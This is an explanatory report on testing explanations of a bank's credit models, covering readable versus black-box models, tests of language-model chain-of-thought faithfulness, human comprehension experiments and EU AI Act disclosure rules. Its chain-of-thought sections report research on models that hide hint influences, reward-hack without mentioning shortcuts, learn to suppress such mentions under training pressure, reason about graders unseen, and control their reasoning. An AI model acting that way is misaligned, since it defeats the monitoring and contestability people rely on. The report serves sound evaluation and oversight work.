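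Rudin argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as loan records. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize for submitting a readable model instead, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds. In a project on New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved its predictions significantly. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a large Rashomon set probably includes at least one readable model, though finding it may take a lot of computation and expertise.

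These examples come from an advocate of readable models, so broader comparisons matter. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up, so a reader can see what each input contributed. After 68,500 model runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

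Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, measured accuracy and size on 24 real data sets. The accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Kind | Average AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
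|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Hundreds of trees | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | Additive, with some pairs of inputs | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Hundreds of trees | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | Weighted patterns | 0.9002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | Weighted patterns and pairs of inputs | 0.8980 | 134 |

The EBM was as accurate as the tree models but had more parts than XGBoost. Its parts are easier to use because a reader can look up one applicant's values in tables, but nobody could take in the whole model at a glance. The compact models scored about 1 AUC point (0.01) lower. Krishnamoorthy developed the two IAIML models, which did not outperform the others on these data sets.

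Evidence from credit scoring is less favourable to Rudin. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit data sets. They found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points. Newer additive models may have narrowed that gap, but the models they compete with have also improved. In *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues found that combinations of different kinds of model performed best on 51 tabular data sets. A readable model that matches XGBoost may therefore still perform worse than the best available system.

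In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested seven readable methods on 79 data sets where the task was to sort cases into two groups, such as borrowers who default and those who don't. No method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a data set didn't reliably predict which method would do best. The software company should therefore try several before it concludes that readable models are too inaccurate.

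Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This reporting requirement would restore much of what was lost when the expert group dropped the pilot list's question about the simplest model. The bank can put it in its contract without waiting for a law.

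Suppose the company trains an EBM on its loan records and sets the cutoff so that the EBM catches as many defaulters as version 3.2. On the company's test data, version 3.2 would wrongly refuse 1,170 of 10,000 borrowers who repaid, and the EBM would wrongly refuse 1,200, or 30 more. But if the bank keeps version 3.2, a threshold of 95 faithful letters in 100 allows about 250 of its 5,000 refused applicants a year to receive the wrong reasons. A wrong refusal is worse than a wrong letter, but a wrong letter can also prevent someone from getting a mistaken refusal overturned. Because the difference in wrong refusals is so small, the bank should choose the EBM unless the company can show that the gap is larger on new data.

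Even then, the bank would have to choose a reference applicant for its letters. Although the formula with three inputs is completely readable, employment gets a Shapley value of 0.1 or 0 depending on the reference applicant. But an applicant's adviser who has the formula can work out both values and challenge the bank's choice.

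## Testing the explanations that language models give of themselves

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot to its website, and the refused applicant asks it to explain the refusal. The chatbot replies that a missed payment and a short time in the current job raised the risk of default. The reply may be well written and plausible but unrelated to how the bank reached its decision.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that generates text one piece at a time by adding a likely continuation of the text so far. It generates explanations the same way as any other text, so it can list the usual reasons for refusing a loan without calculating anything about the particular refusal. TreeSHAP, by contrast, calculates its values from the trees that produced the score.

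The assessor should first find out which model made the decision. If the 400 trees scored the applicant, the chatbot is describing a model other than itself. The company can give the chatbot the reasons from the refusal letter, and once the letter has passed the deletion test, the assessor can check that the chatbot's replies match it. Without those reasons, the chatbot can only guess from the applicant's file.

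An explanation is harder to test when a language model makes the decision itself. The bank might use one for self-employed applicants, whose accounts and letters don't fit into thirty fields. The explanation is then the model's description of its own computation, which nobody can read directly.

### Before the answer or after it

An explanation that the applicant requests after the decision can't have influenced the decision. It may be correct, but it is a reconstruction. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text as input when it writes the decision, so the reasoning can influence it.

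It can still be misleading. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three kinds of failure and match each with a test:

| Failure | What happens in the loan case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The refusal is settled from the start, and the reasoning supplies plausible grounds for it | Add a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
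| Scaffolding | Writing more text gives the network more room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Cut or alter the reasoning |
| Hidden coding | The choice of words carries information that a human reader can't see | Reword the reasoning and check whether performance drops |

No single test detects all three, so they want developers to report results from a whole set of tests.

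### Adding a hint

In a hint test, the assessor gives the model the same question with and without a clue that points to a particular answer. If the clue changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding that models can write reasoning to justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

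The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of knowledge. The hints included an expert's supposed opinion, a visual pattern, and unethically obtained information. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so an assessor shouldn't take length as a sign of candour.

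Chen and colleagues also examined reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. When training made a model rely on hints as shortcuts, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning for 39.7 per cent of its changed answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so for 89.9 per cent, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

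A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, although a short answer would leave out many details anyway. Either way, an applicant who sees only the chatbot's reply may miss an influence acknowledged only in the reasoning, so the assessor should test the two texts separately.

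For the loan case, the assessor could run 200 invented applications with and without a note that a branch manager favours refusal. Suppose the note turns 40 approvals into refusals, and the reasoning mentions it in 14 of them, or 35 per cent. Some decisions will change by chance, so the assessor should also run the applications without the note a second time. If 8 approvals become refusals in that run, the note probably caused only about 32 of the 40 refusals, and the reasoning may have mentioned it in as many as 14 of those 32, or 44 per cent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive for this reason. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse, so the test should use the same instructions as the live system.

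Testers also have to decide what counts as a mention. An explanation such as "The manager's note is consistent with the high debts" acknowledges the note but doesn't make clear that it changed the decision. Young reports that three automated ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave mention rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. A threshold such as "at least 80 per cent" therefore can't be interpreted without the judging rule.

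Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the planted hint leaves the assessor with nothing to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. The model's explanations might still omit other influences.

### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning useless?

In 2025, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the AI evaluation organisation METR published a post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Young summarises this kind of argument as saying that reasoning can be useful without perfectly mirroring the internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that a monitor is looking for.

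The argument is strongest for complicated behaviour. A model can follow an expert's opinion without working anything out, so it has little need to mention that opinion in its reasoning, but it may be unable to plan a long series of steps without writing them down. Someone who monitors an AI agent for sabotage can therefore learn a lot from its written reasoning, even if that reasoning would do badly on a hint test.

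A model's written reasoning is less useful to a refused loan applicant than to someone monitoring the model. The influence that matters most to the applicant may be a single fact, such as nationality or another person's debts, and a model can act on one fact without mentioning it. A low mention rate is therefore a serious defect in loan explanations, even if the same reasoning is good enough for monitoring.

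### Influences that nobody planted

Models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it without adding hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and changes its reasoning to fit. For example, it might answer yes when an assessor asks whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, and yes again when asked whether B is a greater risk than A. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

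*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) is closer to the bank's situation. It tested language models as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, and also in hiring and university admissions. The method searches for attributes that shift a model's decisions by more than chance would but that the model's reasoning doesn't mention.

The assessor could test 500 pairs of applications that are identical except that one name in each pair suggests foreign origin. Suppose the model refuses only the applicant with the foreign-sounding name in 30 pairs, and only the other applicant in 10. The McNemar test, which the paper also uses, compares these two numbers:

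(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

Chance would produce a difference this large about 0.16 per cent of the time. If the assessor tests 20 attributes, one may look significant by luck, so a standard correction divides the usual 5 per cent limit by 20. The result is still significant because it falls below the corrected limit of 0.25 per cent. If the model's reasoning never mentions origin, the assessor has found a hidden influence without planting one. The test covers only the attributes that someone thought to vary.

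### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Hint tests don't show whether the decision depended on the written reasoning. To find out, the assessor can change the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Suppose the model wrote that debts of €11,400 are too high for the applicant's income. The assessor changes the figure to €1,140 in the reasoning, leaves the application as it was, and has the model write a new decision. If the model still refuses in 46 of 50 such cases, the sentence about debts probably had little effect.

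Lanham and colleagues introduced several versions of this test in 2023. As Young describes, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. A result on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence of how much a model's reasoning affects its answers about loans.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning is misleading. The model may have corrected €1,140 to the figure in the application, so the assessor should read how the text continues. The reasoning may also be accurate but unnecessary because the model could reach the same decision without writing anything. This second case will probably become more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training makes them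 better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, as are some models with changed architectures.

A changed answer shows that the text mattered, but it doesn't prove faithfulness, because other influences may have mattered more. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that applies to all these tests: the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

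### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne and colleagues start from what a reader should gain from an explanation. If an applicant's explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict how the model would treat similar applicants. They compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

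Suppose another language model, the predictor, is given an application, the decision on it and a second, slightly different application, and has to predict the second decision. In 200 such cases, it predicts 140 decisions correctly (70 per cent) without the explanations and 158 (79 per cent) with them. The normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations produced 30 per cent of the possible improvement. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

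Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in at most two facts and came from the same real data set, so the differences were realistic. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The result was similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. In its explanation, it cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose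 to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

Some of the gain could come from any sensible explanation, whether or not it reflects the model's own computation. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But for Claude 4.5, the gain was 30.2 per cent with its own explanations and 28.0 per cent with other models' explanations, so about nine-tenths of the benefit was available from models that could only guess at its reasons. An assessor should run the same comparison and report both figures.

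The normalised gain is an average, so it can't show that one applicant's explanation is correct. It also varied by subject, from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes, so the bank needs its own test on loan applications.

### What developers publish about their newest models

The bank can't get these results from its supplier's public documents. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's reports include scores for unfaithful reasoning, which still occurs consistently, but less often in its more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, indicates less faithful reasoning in some scenarios than in a previous-generation model.

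Developers also measure how well a model can control its reasoning when instructed to, because a model that can do this could hide what influenced its answer. OpenAI reported substantially more control in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models, and Anthropic reported slightly more in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google found no more in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for reasoning length. Google's result is weak reassurance because, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model.

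In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The assessor should therefore repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model, even if the new version makes better decisions.

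### When the measure becomes a training target

A company that wants better results on these tests might train its model to pass them. Google has described how this can go wrong. It analysed a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its training score. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
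|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

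Training adjusts a model in whatever way raises its score. If openly discussing shortcuts lowered the score, the model could raise it by not mentioning them. In a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. The first run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the bank could easily make the same mistake. If the software company penalised the loan model for mentioning an applicant's postcode, the postcode might disappear from the explanations but still affect decisions.

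*Position* (2026) argues that developers can nevertheless use faithfulness measures in training. In its version of the test, the developer changes the facts that the model's reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Such training rewards agreement between the stated reasoning and the behaviour, so merely omitting an awkward word is not rewarded. This is a better target than a list of forbidden words, but a model could learn to be consistent only for the kinds of change used in training.

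*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) suggests, as a safeguard, training a model on one kind of explanation and checking whether other kinds improve too. The assessor should likewise keep some test cases, and preferably one whole type of test, secret from the supplier. The bank should also ask whether the supplier rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning. If it did, a low rate of suspicious reasoning is poor evidence of good behaviour.

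### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for influences that its text does not mention. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, describes an example from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used software that translates the network's internal numbers into words. The translations included thoughts about what an automated grader was likely to check, but the model's written reasoning included no such thoughts.

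This method can reveal an omission that nobody thought to test for. But the translation is also generated text, so someone has to check that it is faithful, for example by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. The bank can't use the method on a model it reaches only through a supplier's online service. It would need an open-weight model or an outside evaluator with special access.

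### What an assessor can claim about the chatbot

| Claim | Can the assessor support it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives the same reasons as a letter that passed the deletion test | Yes, by comparing its replies with the letters, if the trees made the decision |
| The language model's explanations help predict its decisions about similar applicants | Yes, as an average over the bank's own test cases |
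| Nationality rarely changes the language model's decisions | Yes, with a limit: if it changes none of 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent |
| The fact that the chatbot named affected this applicant's result | Yes, by changing that fact and running the model many times |
| The chatbot named everything important that affected this applicant's result | No, if a language model made the decision |

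The last claim matters most to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. Because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", it is also risky for the bank to rely on an account that nobody can verify. For now, the bank should make the decision with a model whose reasons it can test, such as the trees or, preferably, the EBM, and use the chatbot only to put those reasons into plain language.

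## Testing whether people notice and understand what they are told

Even if the bank's chatbot repeats the tested reasons accurately, an applicant may misunderstand them or never read them. Of the explainability questions in the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), only the one about surveying users deals with this. A footnote adds that if developers have no direct contact with users, the organisation should make sure users understand the system and should tell the developers about any misunderstandings.

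The bank could meet the survey demand by putting a link in every refusal letter to a form with the question "Did you understand our decision?" Suppose 400 of its 5,000 refused applicants respond, and 340 of them (85 per cent) answer yes. The other 4,600 probably include most of the people who gave up halfway through the letter. The 340 could also include applicants who think they were refused mainly for their short time in the job, when the main reason was their debts, and the bank would never learn of the mistake.

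### Four outcomes to keep apart

An assessor should measure separately whether people notice the information, feel informed by it, understand it and make better decisions with it. An applicant may notice in a decision letter that a model scored their application, and feel well informed because the letter is short and polite, but be unable to say which fact to contest. Another may identify the fact correctly but not complain because the letter gives no address for complaints.

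No single number can replace these measurements. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) treats interpretability as a property that nobody can change or measure directly. Designers can change factors that influence it, such as the number of inputs, and researchers can measure its effects, such as how well people predict the model's output. The bank can likewise change the wording and length of its letter and measure the effect on each of the four outcomes.

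### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaires measure how informed people feel. Hoffman and colleagues published an explanation satisfaction scale in 2018. People rate how much they agree, for example, that the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for their goals.

Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020, with medical AI in mind. It has ten statements, for example that the user needed no help to understand the explanations and found no inconsistencies between them. People rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1. Someone who is neutral about every statement scores 0.6, so a company that advertises "60 per cent causability" may only be reporting that its users were neutral.

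Both questionnaires are cheap and quick, but neither compares people's beliefs with what the model did. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected ratings of explanations and tested people's understanding, and did not find that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped. The bank can still use ratings to learn whether applicants find its letter insulting or too long, but it shouldn't use them to judge whether the letter meets the comprehension criterion.

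### Tasks with right and wrong answers

| Task | Loan case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Will the model recommend refusing this new applicant? | Common sense is often enough to guess |
| Predict the effect of a change | Would the recommendation change if debts fell from €11,400 to €4,000? | The result covers only the changes in the test |
| Spot an error | Is anything wrong with this score or the data behind it? | People search harder when they expect an error |
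| Contest the decision | Which fact would you challenge, with what evidence, and where would you send it? | People may know what to do and not do it |

Researchers most often test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021). The paper describes the theory behind this method as less clear than that behind tests of people's mental models, their ideas of how a system works. It also notes that prediction tasks generally don't show people everything about a model at once. For example, a loan officer might correctly predict the model's decisions in 20 ordinary cases without seeing the one combination of facts that it handles badly.

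The task should match what the person needs to do. Refused applicants have little use for predicting strangers' scores, so their test should be about contesting their own result. For officers, the most important task is to notice when a score is wrong.

### What experiments have found

Hase and Bansal's tests are a good example for the bank to follow because they ruled out several ways to score well without understanding the model. Their 32 participants made more than 2,100 predictions about models that classified text or rows of data. In one kind of test, participants studied examples of a model's behaviour, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output for new cases. In the other, they predicted how the output would change if a case were altered.

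The new cases came without explanations, since an explanation can give away the answer. The researchers also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by working out the correct answer themselves and assuming the model gave the same one. The researchers compared every result with people's performance on examples that had no explanations.

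Hase and Bansal found clear evidence of a benefit for only two of the five methods they tested. LIME made people's predictions of a model's output on tabular data about 11 percentage points more accurate. A method that explains a case by comparing it with a similar known example helped people predict how changes to the input would affect the output. The study was too small to show that the other methods are useless, but a company that buys explanation software can't assume the software helps.

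People can also struggle to follow simple models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out the output of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, both for a given input and after a small change to it. Participants became less accurate as the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons increased. An applicant may therefore be unable to work through a readable credit model with thirty inputs, although an adviser with a spreadsheet could.

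*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, raises doubts about the benefits of readable models. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

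People who saw the formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect information overload, because people reading a formula may pay less attention to what is odd about the apartment.

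The experiment is evidence against assuming that officers will catch more errors because they can see how the model works. The bank might do better to highlight unusual values in the file than to display all the calculations. A readable model may still be worth having because it lets an auditor or an applicant's adviser check the reasons for a decision, which the experiment didn't test.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. The experiments covered very different tasks, so the average doesn't show whether explanations would help loan officers. The bank needs its own evidence before it counts an explanation screen as a safeguard.

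Few developers of explanation methods could supply that evidence. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported some form of human study. The keyword search may have missed some studies, and papers that use explanations only to debug models don't need a test with the public. Even if the true share were five times as high, more than 96 per cent of the papers would have no human study.

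### A test for refused applicants

To test the bank's letter, each participant could read the files and refusal letters of two invented applicants. One letter gives debts of €11,400 as the main reason for refusal, but the applicant's loan statements add up to €4,000. Correcting the figure would lead to approval. The other file contains no error. Participants would see the files in random order and wouldn't know how many errors there are.

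For each file, the assessor asks participants whether they would contest the refusal and, if so, which fact they would challenge, what evidence they would send and where. An answer to the faulty file counts as correct only if it names the debts, suitable evidence and the right address. The error-free file helps identify people who contest everything. The assessor should report how many do, because a letter that made everyone suspicious would otherwise appear to work very well.

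The test needs a comparison group, because some readers would find the wrong debt just by comparing the documents, without help from the letter. The assessor should assign people at random to receive either the bank's current letter or a revised one. A third group could receive a letter with no reasons, which would show how much the reasons in either version help.

Suppose 50 per cent answer correctly with the current letter, and the bank hopes to reach 65 per cent with the new one. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

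n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning the test would detect a true rise of this size four times out of five. The formula gives about 167 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 170. Comparing two letters therefore takes about 340 people, or 380 if one in ten drops out. Detecting a smaller rise, to 60 per cent, would take about 390 people per group.

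The earlier criterion used 60 readers and required 48 correct answers. That sample can give a rough estimate for one letter, since 48 out of 60 is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 to 88 per cent. If the 60 readers were split between two letters, the sample would be far too small to detect most improvements. A new letter could also pass the comparison with the old one and still fail the 80 per cent threshold, for example by raising the share of correct answers from 50 to 65 per cent.

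### Finding the right participants

The assessor should recruit people who have recently applied for consumer credit, including some whom a lender refused. Bank employees know too much about credit to stand in for applicants. Members of online survey panels are easier to recruit, but they are used to reading instructions on a screen and answering questions about them, so the assessor should recruit some participants by post or through debt-advice charities.

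An average can also hide a group that struggles to understand the letter. Suppose 200 people take the test and 160 answer correctly, which meets the threshold of 80 per cent. The 200 might include 160 native speakers, of whom 136 answer correctly (85 per cent), and 40 people reading in a second language, of whom only 24 do (60 per cent). With only 40 people, the confidence interval for the second group runs from about 45 to 74 per cent, so the assessor should recruit more second-language readers than their share of applicants would suggest. If the bank sends letters in several languages, it needs to test every version, because a translator can easily turn "debts recorded in your name" into "debts you have taken out", and the applicant then can't see that the record might be wrong and open to dispute.

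ALTAI covers disability under fairness rather than transparency. It has questions on whether information about the system is usable with assistive technology such as screen readers, and whether the organisation consulted people who need such technology. A chart of the main reasons for the bank's decision, for example, is useless to a blind applicant unless the bank also gives the reasons as text. Test participants should use their own equipment and take as long as they need.

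An assessor can find most of the serious barriers by watching eight or ten screen-reader users work through the letter, so there is no need to recruit 170, which may be impossible. If one of them can't reach the paragraph on complaints, the bank should fix the letter without waiting for an estimate of how many others have the same problem. The assessor should also watch people who have cognitive disabilities or who read poorly, because an extra page of reasons can do them more harm than good.

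### A test for loan officers

The bank may have only 40 loan officers, so each has to judge several files. Suppose every officer judges 20, ten with the model's main reasons on the screen and ten with only the score. Five files in each set contain an error, such as another person's debts. No officer sees the same file twice, and each file appears with reasons for half the officers and without them for the rest.

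| Result | Score only | Score and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files that officers questioned | 90 of 200 (45%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Sound files that officers questioned | 8 of 200 (4%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Officers find more errors when the screen shows reasons, but they also raise more false alarms. Real files contain far fewer errors than the test files, so the assessor should convert these percentages into numbers of real files before deciding whether the change is worthwhile. If 2 per cent of files are faulty, 1,000 files contain 20 faulty ones and 980 sound ones. With reasons, officers would question 12 faulty files instead of 9, but also 98 sound files instead of 39. The bank would carry out 59 more needless checks to catch three more errors. That is worthwhile if a check means phoning the applicant, but perhaps not if it delays the loan by a month.

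The 200 answers in each cell give less information than answers from 200 different people would, because each officer gives five answers and a careful officer gives five good ones. If answers from the same officer have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 are equivalent to about 200/(1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 111 independent answers. Comparing each officer's results with and without reasons recovers some of the lost precision, since a careful officer is careful in both conditions.

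Officers will probably concentrate harder in a test than in their normal work. The bank can add occasional test files to the normal workload if it has told staff about the practice and no real applicant's case depends on the files. If officers find 60 per cent of errors in the test room and 20 per cent at their desks, the second figure is the measure of the bank's oversight.

### Notices that people are dealing with AI

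For chatbots, whether people notice what they are told now matters legally. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. For the bank's chatbot, the provider is the software company, or the bank itself if it had the chatbot built and runs it under its own name. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

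The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which cover Article 50, come close to defining a test. Under the guidelines, information is clear if the person concerned finds it noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and distinguishable if people can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. A notice that people can easily miss in normal use fails. The Commission settled the text on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By November, the guidelines were available in 23 languages on a web page that describes them as adopted. They are guidance, so a court could interpret the article differently.

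The guidelines rule out some common practices. Each of these notices is insufficient on its own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a general statement that "services on this website use AI"
- a vague name such as "assistant"
- a technical remark that the system uses a large language model

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. But in riskier settings, including financial advice and complaints handling, the European Commission says periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. The bank's chatbot explains refusals to people who may want to complain, so it probably needs reminders. The provider must also make sure that the chatbot says it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused.

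An exception applies when it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt and give helpdesk chatbots as an example that doesn't qualify. Most people know that chatbots exist, but this doesn't show that they recognise one when they use it.

People learn to ignore messages they see constantly, so more reminders are not always better. The guidelines mention this "banner blindness" but don't specify how many reminders are too many. An assessor can find out by giving recruited participants a realistic task, such as asking the chatbot why the bank refused a loan, and varying the notice. Afterwards, the assessor should first ask "Who or what answered you?", before mentioning AI.

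Some participants should see no notice, because many people would guess correctly anyway. Suppose 84 of 100 people with the notice answer that it was an AI system, compared with 60 of 100 without it. The notice informed about 24 of the 40 who would otherwise not have known:

(0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.6

The bank should run this comparison in a closed test before launch. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so the bank can't withhold the notice from real customers.

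The notice should tell people that they are using an AI system and, according to the guidelines, help them decide how far to trust its answers. To test the second purpose, the assessor can have the chatbot give a deadline for complaints that contradicts the one in the refusal letter, and count how many people check the date. If the number is the same with and without the notice, people have seen the notice but not changed how they treat the answers.

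The notice about the chatbot also leaves out the more important fact that another model scored the application. The duty under Article 26(11) to tell applicants about that model doesn't apply yet, but the guidelines allow a combined notice. After reading a combined notice, applicants should be able to say which system answered their questions and which affected their loan, and the assessor should ask them to do so.

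### Labels on AI-generated content

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. If a language model words the refusal letter, the applicant learns nothing from this mark, because people can't see it.

The fourth paragraph requires deployers to make a visible or audible disclosure, but only for deepfakes and for text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if someone has reviewed its substance and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty does not cover a private refusal letter. It would probably cover a lifelike AI-generated video of a customer praising the bank's loans, even if the customer never existed, because under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, "existing" persons include those who could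 plausibly exist.

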